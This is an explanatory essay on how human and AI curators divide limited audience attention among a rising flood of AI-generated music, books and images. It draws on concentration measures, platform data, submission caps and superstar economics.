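# How AI curators allocate human attention when works outnumber audiences

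## Attention as a fixed budget and how its distribution is measured

A curator is any person or system that chooses which of all existing works an audience gets to see, and in what order. Examples include a newspaper editor, a bestseller list and the home page of a streaming service. In an AI curator, a learned model makes these choices. Such systems already steer much of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study by Netflix's own researchers, attributes about 80% of viewing on Netflix to its recommender system. Netflix viewing totaled 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

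AI models now produce songs, books, videos and papers faster than people can listen to, read or watch them. A generated work is one that comes wholly or mostly from an AI model. The music service Deezer receives 75,000 AI tracks a day (*Dream machine*, 2026), while its listeners have the same number of waking hours as in 2016. As more works compete for those hours, the curator's choices matter more.

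### Simon's argument and the attention budget

The economist Herbert Simon used rabbits to explain the scarcity of attention in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". His neighbours had bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female. Simon wrote that whether the neighbourhood was now rich in rabbits depended on the supply of lettuce. Many rabbits make lettuce scarce, so it has to be allocated among them. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of information overload*, 2015).

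Simon added that the recipient bears most of the burden of information. The time a reader spends on a newspaper, for example, is worth far more than its price. A system therefore relieves its users only if it takes in more information than it passes on. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, retells Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and staff could read the extra dispatches.

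People's attention budget is the total time they have for works of a given kind. Americans aged 15 and over had 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025 and spent half of it watching television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Summary* (2026). They read for 16 minutes a day, according to the agency's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). People in the UK watched 4 hours 30 minutes of video a day at home in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Tuning into YouTube* (2025), and 4 hours 27 minutes in 2025, according to its *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026). YouTube viewing grew by 18% from 2024 to 2025, to 41 minutes, so other kinds of video must have lost time.

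The budget is not strictly constant. EMARKETER's *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update* (2026) forecasts that US adults will spend a record 13 hours 26 minutes a day with media, partly because of generative AI. A total that far above leisure time must include media in the background of work and chores, and it probably counts some hours twice. Minutes are also a crude measure, since attention includes more than time spent. Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel as Simon, pointed out that it includes interpreting a thing, deciding how to respond and learning from the result. But the argument about scarcity requires only that the budget grow more slowly than the number of works.

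If an audience has *A* hours and there are *N* works, the average work gets *A*/*N* hours. For example, if each of a town's 100,000 people reads for 16 minutes a day, together they read for about 9.7 million hours a year. If all of that time goes to books, and a book takes eight hours, they complete about 1.2 million readings a year.

| Books available | Average readings per book per year |
|---|---|
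| 10,000 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 |

To keep the average at 122 after a tenfold rise in supply, everyone in town would have to read for 2 hours 40 minutes a day, about half the average American's leisure time.

Finding out which books are good draws on the same budget. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) makes this point about video platforms that test new uploads on viewers in stages. If ten people in the town each gave ten minutes to every book, a million books would use up about 17% of the year's reading, and six million would use all of it.

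### From a finished work to an audience

An average does not show which books get the readings. That depends on a series of steps that is similar on most large platforms. A work enters a catalogue. A fast, rough search picks candidates for one person, and a slower model ranks them. The interface displays the top few, the person chooses among them or leaves, and the choice goes back into the system as data.

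The social network X is unusually open about its For You feed, whose code it released in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. According to X's documentation (2026), the feed draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else. To choose candidates from everyone else, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts with muted words and anything the user has already seen.

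For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a block counts −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.08. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores −0.08, so it ranks lower even though a like is more likely. The system then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones. The user's engagement with those posts, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, plays and watch time, becomes part of the history that shapes the next set of results.

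A slot in the feed gives a work exposure, the chance to be noticed. Attention is what people then give it. The early steps of the chain matter because a post that misses the candidate search gets no exposure, however highly the ranking model would have scored it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with this bottleneck, in which each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, and could recommend only songs among those four. A work that nobody sees also produces no data, so the system's estimate of it doesn't improve.

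### Editors, charts, recommenders and language models

Curators differ in what they base their judgments on and in whether they show everyone the same selection. A human editor reads or listens to the work itself, so can recognise merit in something without an audience. But an editor can get through only a limited number of manuscripts a year, and every reader of a magazine gets the same selection.

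A popularity chart ranks works by how often people have chosen them, regardless of content. This takes almost no computation, whatever the size of the catalogue. Everyone sees the same list, and a new work starts at the bottom.

A personalised recommender uses each person's history and the behaviour of others to estimate what that person would choose, so two users may see no titles in common. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity-based system would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse, while replacing it with matrix factorisation, an older method of personalisation, would cut engagement by 4%. These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' behaviour, since Netflix did not make either change. A personalised recommender's weak point is cold start, the difficulty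 of placing a work that has no audience data yet.

Given a description such as "a short novel about a lighthouse", a language model typically returns a handful of titles. Sometimes a search engine supplies the candidates and the model only ranks them. In other cases the model generates titles directly from what it learned in training, so there is no candidate list to inspect. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) treats this as a change in how exposure is allocated. In that study, Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, learned from news readers' browsing sessions to produce the title a reader would open next. The titles such a model can produce depend heavily on which ones appeared in its training data and how often.

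Real systems mix these types. For example, the ranking model in X's feed derives from Grok-1, a language model, but it uses engagement histories as a recommender does.

### The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

To compare curators, researchers need numbers for how unevenly attention falls. Both of the usual measures start from market shares, that is, each work's fraction of all plays, views or readings. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

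HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring gives large shares most of the weight. The index equals 1 when one work has everything and 1/*N* when *N* works are equal. The Gini coefficient compares every work with every other:

*G* = (1 / 2*N*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ|

It is 0 when all shares are equal, and its maximum is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which approaches 1 in a large catalogue.

If five songs receive 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all plays, the HHI is the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. Its inverse, about 3.1, is the number of equally popular songs that would give the same HHI. For the Gini coefficient, the differences in share within the ten pairs of songs add up to 2.00. The formula counts each pair twice, for a total of 4.00. Dividing by 2 × 5 gives 0.40, which is half the maximum of 0.80 for five songs.

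Competition authorities calculate the HHI from percentages rather than fractions, so its maximum is 10,000 and the five songs score 3,250. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is meant for mergers between firms and does not suit songs, because even five songs with equal shares would exceed it, with a score of 2,000.

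Works that nobody plays raise the Gini coefficient but leave the HHI unchanged. In the example, adding five unheard songs raises the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.70, and adding 95 raises it to 0.97, even though listeners' choices are the same. The HHI stays at 0.325 because a song with no plays has a share of zero, which adds nothing to the sum of squares. A rising Gini coefficient when many generated works are being added is therefore weak evidence that curators have begun to favour hits, and it should be checked against the HHI or the share of the top works.

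### Head, middle and tail

The most popular works in a catalogue form its head and the least popular its tail, as *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) defines the terms for music, and the middle lies between them. The cutoffs are a matter of convention. Aridor and colleagues put the top 5% of titles in the head and the bottom 50% in the tail. *A Missing Information Loss function for implicit feedback datasets* (2018) instead defines the head as the smallest set of top titles that covers a third of views. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) argues that the threshold should depend on the catalogue.

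The rule for dividing a catalogue into head, middle and tail can change a finding. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, the Netflix researchers' cuts give 500 head titles, 4,500 middle titles and 5,000 tail titles. Adding 90,000 generated films that nobody watches expands the top 5% to 5,000 titles, so the head absorbs the old middle and the old tail moves into the new middle. If the head were instead defined as the most-watched titles that together account for a third of views, it would not change.

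### How unequal, how arbitrary, and how good for people

Neither index shows whether the leading works lead for a reason. Suppose history ran again with the same works and the same people. Some of a hit's audience would come back to it, and some would go to other works. The part that would go elsewhere is arbitrary concentration. The table gives two runs of three imaginary markets with five works each. Its last column shows the share of all attention that moves to a different work in the second run.

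| Market | Shares in first run (%) | Shares in second run (%) | Gini | HHI | Attention that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled hit | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Lucky hit | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 80, 5, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 75% |
| Close race | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 30% |

The settled hit is very unequal but not arbitrary. In the close race, the shares are fairly even, but the order is entirely a matter of luck, and the leader of the first run loses two thirds of its audience in the second. The lucky hit has the same Gini coefficient and HHI as the settled hit. Hashemi and colleagues likewise observe that two worlds of their AI agents can be similarly unequal while the recommendations go to entirely different songs.

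An ordinary market runs only once, so its sales figures cannot show whether a hit would succeed again or was just lucky. Experimenters get around this by running parallel worlds, which are separate copies of one market with the same works and similar participants. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in 2006 with 14,341 people and unfamiliar songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They measured inequality within each world and unpredictability, the average difference in a song's market share between worlds.

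How predictable a market is doesn't show whether its outcome serves people. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) notes that an unpredictable market is not necessarily inefficient. If five songs are equally good, listeners lose nothing when chance decides which one becomes a hit, though the other four musicians may. A work that becomes a hit every time the market is rerun may still be something people click on and later wish they had skipped. In that case, their engagement differs from their considered preference, which is what they endorse on reflection.

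Equal shares of attention don't guarantee that people get works that suit them. Suppose there are five people and five books, each book ideal for a different person. If a curator gives each person a different book, every book gets a 20% share and the Gini coefficient is 0, whether all the matches are right or all are wrong. In their Netflix study, Aridor and colleagues therefore also counted how many titles people watched for a set time and how many they rated with a thumbs-up. Those counts reflect what viewers want better than a concentration index does, but they record behaviour on the platform and leave out what viewers think of it afterwards.

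## How many generated works there are and how much attention they receive

### Music on Deezer

Deezer has run a detector for generated music on its uploads since January 2025. At the start, Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the audio news site StereoNET. By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). At three minutes each, that many tracks would take more than six months to play continuously. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) says generated tracks made up the majority of a whole month's uploads, but in its notes Deezer claims a majority only on peak days.

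Generated tracks get 1 to 3% of streams, and many of those streams are fraudulent. Streaming services typically pay artists from a common pool in proportion to plays, so a fraudster can upload thousands of cheap tracks and have software play them. Up to 85% of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% for the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer pays no royalties on fraudulent plays. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

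The low share of streams is an imperfect measure of demand. Deezer removes every generated track it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, some 42 million by August 2026, and gives this as the reason for the low share. Listeners can still find these tracks through search or a link. The share of streams is also hard to compare with the share of uploads, because the upload figure covers only new music while the streaming figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of older songs. New human-made songs would also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads.

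The count leaves out songs that musicians made partly with AI, and it depends on the detector's accuracy. The company estimates that the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks, or some 180 a day, and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones.

The playlists that people bring to Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without the exclusion. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully generated track. Yet in an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different people, and a library of hundreds of tracks can easily include one that is generated. The figures also don't show how often anyone plays these tracks. Still, generated music evidently reaches many ordinary listeners when curators don't exclude it.

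Many listeners probably don't recognise AI music. In the 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two generated songs and one human-made song. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users said they would filter out fully generated tracks. These answers are closer to considered preference than the engagement recorded by the playlists, and the two seem to differ here.

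### Books on Amazon

Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text but doesn't pass this information on to customers. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search pages to count more than ten million new English-language ebooks in 30 categories from 2020 through 2025. They drew a random sample of 331,360 titles and collected each book's sales rank, star rating and number of ratings. For 48,193 of these books, they also ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classed the whole preview as human-written.

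Monthly releases of new books held at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Growth varied widely by subject. The peak month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the peak month of 2022, while the number of new books on education and teaching did not grow. The share of new books with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how an author produced the text. But release counts provide a check without using a detector. If all growth since 2022 came from AI, 200,000 of 300,000 monthly releases, or 67%, would be AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that this estimate stayed close to the detector-based one throughout the period.

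Readers used the AI books much less than the human-written ones. Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by the number of ratings, which tracks sales closely in a separate dataset. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for human-written books, partly because AI books are newer and concentrated in different categories. Among books from the same category and month, AI books are projected to have 61% fewer ratings six years after release. Their average star rating is also lower, at 4.22 compared with 4.46.

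Most of the gap between AI and non-AI books comes from who uses AI. Newcomers and authors whose earlier books sold poorly adopted it more often. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, 35 to 40% of the gap remained, and this remaining gap shrank from 2023 to 2025.

The average new book lost readers, but the number of books with a modest readership rose. Faster growth in releases brought no detectable improvement among the top 200 new titles in a category each month, but it did bring improvement at lower ranks. For example, the 500th most popular new book in a fast-growing category had more readers than the 500th had before.

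To estimate what this was worth to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond the price they pay. In their model, the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

where δⱼ is the average appeal of book *j* and σ, between 0 and 1, expresses how readily new books substitute for one another. Since each new book reaches a tiny part of the population, the gain from AI books depends almost entirely on their share of readership, *x*:

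gain ≈ (1 − *x*)^−(1 − σ) − 1

The table shows the readership that this approximation gives for the gains in the May 2026 version of the paper, which uses σ = 0.443.

| Year | AI share of new books, high point of the year | Gain in consumer surplus | Implied AI share of readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.44% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.26% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | over 60% | 7.23% | 12% |

The gain is smaller than the readership because many readers of an AI book would otherwise have read something else. The 2025 gain falls to 3.2% if books are closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) and rises to 9.8% if they are more distinct (σ = 0.25).

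In the latest abstract of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, previously titled with "Quality" instead of "Usage", Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" and give no percentage. Their original version, from January 2026, estimated that language models could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. The conclusion changed because the later work addressed a different question and had better data. The January version had no AI detection and estimated a long-run state of the market under the new, higher rate of production. The May version identified AI books directly and estimated what readers would have lost in a given year without them.

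The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) compares all releases of 2023–25 with those of 2020–22 and estimates that surplus rose by roughly 5%. Surplus would have dropped by 13% if quality had fallen without any rise in the number of titles.

All these calculations leave out the time and effort readers spend searching for books. The May estimate removes the AI books and assumes that readers would find and value the remaining books as before. If the extra titles make good books harder to find, the true gain is smaller than 7% and could be negative.

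Authors may also lose income even if readers gain. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of sales and 10% of the top-selling 5% of titles. The most successful of these books earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

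Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while their revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The gap between these figures overstates the dilution of the market, because the sample contains only books published from January 2023 on and so starts from almost nothing. Comparing each book's first 90 days on sale avoids this problem. On that measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text.

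Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found no sign that AI had driven out established authors, who published more than before. Both findings can be true, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each. Neither study establishes how much AI contributed to the fall in revenue.

### Crowding out and variety in stock images

A large marketplace for stock images provides better evidence on cause and effect. In December 2022 it began to accept generated images, but for legal reasons it continued to ban those featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market. They used the 395 brand keywords as a control group and measured how much more the other markets changed than these did.

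Generated images crowded out other work but increased variety. The number of active artists rose by 88%, while artists who didn't use generative AI left at a rate of about 23%. Artists published 78% more images a month in total, even though output made without AI fell by about 800 images a month. Variety, measured by how much new images differed from earlier ones in the same market, rose by 28 to 35%.

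Buyers wanted the new images, and total sales rose by an estimated 39%. But the number of new images rose by an estimated 78%, so sales per new image fell by about a fifth (1.39 / 1.78 = 0.78). In niche markets, production shifted almost entirely to generated images.

These results may not carry over to music or novels. The buyers are businesses that prefer pictures nobody has used before, which favours new images, whereas people replay old songs. The platform also labels generated images, lets buyers filter them, screens out near-duplicates and suspends artists who lie about using AI. Goldberg and Lam's theoretical model shows how a less orderly market could fail. In the model, searching takes effort. If generated images are cheap enough to flood the market and poor enough to disappoint, buyers give up and sales fall. When this happens depends partly on how well the platform does the curator's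 job of matching buyers to images.

### The random long tail

A large increase in mostly weak works can still help audiences, because it's hard to predict which works will be good. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) develops this argument for recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as costs fell. The familiar "long tail" argument is instead that an online shop has room for obscure songs that a local shop can't stock. That benefit is limited, because each extra song appeals to fewer people than those already stocked.

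Cheaper production can bring a larger benefit. A record label releases a song if the revenue it forecasts exceeds the cost. The forecast equals the song's true revenue plus an error. When costs fall, the label also releases songs with weaker forecasts, and if the errors are large, some of those songs become hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel compare releasing more songs to drawing more times from an urn, and call the result the random long tail. In their model, tripling the catalogue with songs chosen by forecast adds nearly 20 times as much consumer surplus as tripling it with songs known in advance to be the least popular. The size of the effect depends on how unpredictable success is.

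Suppose a song's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and listeners can recognise quality once they hear a song. The best of *n* songs then has an expected quality of 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 91 for 10 songs and 97 for 30. The table also covers cases where listeners don't try every song or the 20 new songs come from a worse range.

| Songs available | Songs tried | Expected quality of the best song found |
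|---|---|---|
| 10 songs, range 0–100 | all 10 | 91 |
| 30 songs, range 0–100 | all 30 | 97 |
| 30 songs, range 0–100 | only the 10 old ones | 91 |
| 10 songs, range 0–100, and 20 new ones, range 0–50 | all 30 | 91 |
| 10 songs, range 0–100, and 20 new ones, range 0–50 | 10 at random | 76 |

The gain from 91 to 97 disappears if nobody samples the new songs, however good some of them are. If the new songs are generally worse and listeners choose blindly, the larger catalogue leaves them worse off, because most of their ten tries go to weak songs. A curator could prevent that by showing only the old songs, but it would miss any new song that was better. In practice, sampling takes even more listening than the example suggests, because one listen is rarely enough to judge a song.

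Aguiar and Waldfogel recognise that listeners benefit from good new songs only if they discover them. They cite the growing share of independent labels and new artists among best-selling music as evidence that listeners did so after digitisation. Good songs are harder to discover among generated music. The number of new music products took eight years to triple, whereas daily deliveries of generated tracks to Deezer rose about ninefold in under two years, and Deezer recommends none of those it detects. The Amazon data look more like a milder version of the table's fourth row, in which new works come from a lower range of quality and barely improve the top of the market.

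### Labels, filters, removal and upload caps

Some platforms and conferences now limit or mark works before audiences spend time on them. Bandcamp, an online music store, banned generated music in early 2026, as We Rave You (2026) reported. Others use labels, which leave the choice to the audience but require reliable information about the works. Deezer uses its detector to label albums. Spotify's AI Credits let artists identify how they used AI, according to Fortune (2026). Voluntary disclosure is unreliable when artists expect a label to put listeners off. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

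Deezer plans to add a setting before the end of 2026 that lets users remove music labeled as fully generated from their search results. Search is one of the main ways these tracks still reach listeners.

Deezer also announced in July 2026 that it would delete generated tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Listeners lose little in the short run when Deezer deletes unplayed tracks. But a track that the service never recommends is likely to go unplayed whatever its quality. Deezer already exercises power over artists when it withholds exposure, and doing so also helps determine which tracks it deletes.

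Amazon caps self-publishing at three books a day per author, which still allows more than a thousand a year. The sample in the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study includes one author with 456 titles, which had 37 ratings in total. The cap stops only the most extreme volumes, and someone with several accounts might avoid it.

Academic conferences have set much tighter caps, because expert reviewers have to read each submission. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission is public, names its authors and needs a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions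 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The cap doesn't limit how many authors can submit, though the total might have been higher without it.

Two machine-learning conferences chose looser general limits and stricter ones for newcomers. AISTATS allows 12 submissions per author for 2027, but only three for anyone without an earlier paper at one of four major conferences. ICLR allows 20, and fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before. It also limits each author to one paper that has no qualified ICLR reviewer among its authors. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no such reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

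ICLR's organisers acknowledge that many of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent. A cap on submissions per author therefore loses some good work, as expected if good papers are scattered randomly through the long tail. But it also makes authors choose among their own papers before reviewers spend time on them. This works best when authors can judge the quality of their papers, and someone who submits AI-written papers without understanding them has little basis for choosing.

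## Why a few works win most of the audience: superstar theory

Caps and filters reduce the number of works competing for attention, but the remaining works still get unequal shares. A superstar effect occurs when small differences in quality or fame produce very large differences in audience or income. The economists Sherwin Rosen, Moshe Adler and Glenn MacDonald each offered an explanation in the 1980s, but they disagree about how much of the winners' success comes from being better.

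### Rosen: one performer can serve everyone

Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" assumes that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Rosen remarked that hearing several mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance" (quoted in Schulze's handbook chapter *Superstars*).

Rosen modelled this with a fixed cost of consumption. Besides the price *p*, every performance costs the listener an amount *s*, such as the value of the time it takes. If the performance has quality *z*, the listener pays (*p* + *s*)/*z* per unit of quality. Listeners go wherever that figure is lowest, so all performers who keep an audience must offer the same figure, *v*. Their prices are therefore

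*p* = *vz* − *s*

Because *s* is the same for everyone, a performer who is 10% better can charge more than 10% extra.

Rosen's other condition is that one performance can serve many people at once. A recording, unlike a concert, can reach any number of listeners at almost no extra cost. Better performers therefore charge more and serve more people. If *m*(*z*) is the audience that maximises a performer's income, a small improvement in quality raises income by *v* × *m*(*z*). That gain is larger for performers with larger audiences, so income rises ever more steeply with talent (it is convex).

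For example, suppose a listener's time is worth $5 per performance and *v* is $1. Serving *m* people live costs *m*²/200 dollars. Recording then cuts this cost to a hundredth of that amount. The best performers serve many more listeners, and competition lowers *v*, say to $0.60.

| Quality | Price, live | Income, live | Price, recorded | Income, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3 | $450 | – | $0 |
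| 10 | $5 | $1,250 | $1 | $5,000 |
| 11 | $6 | $1,800 | $1.60 | $12,800 |

The best performer is only 10% better than the next one, but earns 44% more before recording and 156% more afterwards. The weakest performer loses the whole audience, because even a free performance of quality 8 takes $5 worth of the listener's time, or about $0.63 per unit of quality, which is more than the others charge.

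On platforms where everything is free or comes with the same subscription, a weaker work can't make up for lower quality with a lower price, because listeners spend only their time on each work. A generated song takes as long to hear as any other, even if it costs nothing to make.

In Rosen's account, the winners are better than their rivals, but by less than their rewards suggest. The same people would win if history ran again, so none of the concentration would be arbitrary. *Dream machine* similarly predicts that audiences will give their scarce attention to the generated works that earn it.

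Schulze points out that Rosen's model, taken literally, allows only two or three film stars of each gender. But tastes differ and people like variety. Rosen also assumed that everyone can see how good each performer is, and did not explain how stars emerge.

Other economists have questioned whether talent and recording are enough to make stars rich. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot argued in 1998 that a runner-up can always cut prices, which limits the star's premium to the small difference in talent. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, likewise argues that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. These objections concern income more than attention, because a star who has to charge very little can still attract the whole audience.

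### Adler: stars among equals

Adler's 1985 article "Stardom and Talent" proposed that stars are often no more talented than many artists who fail. Adler's 2005 chapter with the same title explains that people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist. They acquire this knowledge, which economists call consumption capital, from the works themselves, from conversations with others who know them and from the press. Conversation partners and press coverage are easier to find for a popular artist, so people prefer artists whom others already follow.

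When artists are equally talented, consumers at first choose among them at random. One artist happens to end up slightly ahead, which makes that artist a little more rewarding to follow, so other consumers switch. An artist can also gain the initial lead by spending money, whether or not they are more talented. Adler mentions authors who buy their own books to get onto a bestseller list and musicians who pay for radio play.

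In a simple version of the argument, a listener's enjoyment equals the artist's quality plus 4 points times the share of the listener's friends who follow the artist. A star of quality 10 whom everyone follows is worth 14 points. An unknown artist of quality 13 is better but would give only 13 points to a listener who switched alone, so nobody switches. Cutting the price may not help either, which is why Adler sees a barrier to entry where Rosen sees open competition.

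The audience may also misjudge the artists it ignores. A fair comparison between a star and an unknown artist would require equal familiarity with both, but listeners have far more practice in enjoying the star, so they conclude that the unknown artist "is not as good". Adler calls the resulting ranking a hierarchy of "pseudo-talent". Ratings and play counts would have the same bias if a curator used them as measures of quality.

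On this theory, an artist must be good enough to be a star but need not be the best, and which artist wins is mostly arbitrary. If history ran again, another artist of similar talent would probably win. Concentration still benefits the audience, because people enjoy having an artist in common, whoever it is.

### MacDonald: careers as repeated screening

*The Economics of Rising Stars* (MacDonald, 1988) describes an occupation in which nobody knows in advance who will perform well, but past performance helps to predict future performance. Many young people enter and earn well below what they could make elsewhere. Only the few who succeed stay, and they are highly paid. As Schulze explains the model, performers with a bad first review leave, while those with a good one draw larger crowds at higher prices because audiences run less risk of a bad evening.

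In a hypothetical group of 1,000 newcomers, 200 are strong and give a good show 90% of the time, while the other 800 are weak and do so 30% of the time. Anyone who gives a bad show leaves.

| Good shows in a row | Strong performers left | Weak performers left | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 3 | 146 | 22 | 87% |

After three shows, most survivors deserve their place. But 54 strong performers have each left because of one bad night, and a few weak ones have stayed through luck. Some of the concentration is therefore arbitrary. More shows would reduce the number of weak performers who remain.

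In the example, screening makes audiences sit through 580 bad shows in the first round alone. Yet Tervio (2009) shows that a market can screen too little. Employers bid for workers they know to be mediocre instead of trying novices, who are less talented on average but might turn out to be excellent. High pay then reflects a shortage of proven talent, even if undiscovered talent is plentiful.

Generated works make screening harder because they increase the number of newcomers. Their makers can also easily start again under another name after a failure, so the audience learns less from a bad record about who made the next work.

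### Attempts to separate talent from luck

Testing these theories requires a measure of talent that doesn't depend on success. William Hamlen measured the harmonic richness of 115 singers' voices and compared it with their record sales from 1955 to 1987. Singers with richer voices sold more, but sales rose proportionally much less than richness did. This seems to contradict Rosen's theory, but Schulze objects that a rich voice is a poor measure of talent in popular music. Bob Dylan's fame, for instance, doesn't rest on a rich voice.

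Kee Chung and Raymond Cox instead looked at the distribution of gold records from 1958 to 1989. Among performers who had any, the share with exactly *i* gold records was close to 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). By that formula, half have only one, and a tenth have ten or more. Even with no differences in talent, the same distribution arises if each buyer tends to pick records in proportion to their previous sales and occasionally picks a new one. Schulze notes that it could also arise if buyers want the highest quality but differ somewhat in taste and like variety, so the shape of the distribution can't show whether the stars deserved their success.

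The Queen Elizabeth piano competition gives a cleaner test because its organisers draw the order of appearance at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affects the results, and that pianists who do well there go on to have more successful careers. Since the draw is unrelated to talent, part of that later success must be luck. Adler suggests that the competition gives listeners a common artist to follow. Listeners might also mistake the ranking for a measure of talent.

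### Television as a natural experiment

Rosen's theory also predicts what happens when technology lets one performer reach more people. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2019) tests this prediction on American entertainers when television arrived. Before television, the largest live shows in a local market drew an average audience of 1,165, while the median television station could reach around 75,000 households.

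Early television stations had to film mostly live and near their antennas, so many cities had their own television stars. Koenig used census data on the wages of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers to compare 722 local labour markets, with and without local filming, before and after stations opened. The government had awarded licences mainly according to fixed features of each place, such as its population, so stations did not simply open where entertainers were already doing well.

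Two historical accidents helped to rule out other explanations. First, the regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing television licences until 1952. Top pay did not change in places that narrowly missed getting a station. Second, videotape arrived in 1956 and production moved to New York and Los Angeles, after which the effects on local stars disappeared elsewhere.

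A local station raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by about 15%. The share of all entertainers' income going to the top 1% in a local market rose from 3.8% to 7.5%. The share going to the top 0.1% roughly quadrupled, while the share going to the top 10% grew by only 30%.

The number of mid-level entertainment jobs, those that paid between the 75th and 90th percentiles of American wages, fell by about half. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% where households could receive television. At county fairs, spending on grandstand shows fell while spending on rides and sweets held up, which suggests that television replaced the live entertainment most similar to it.

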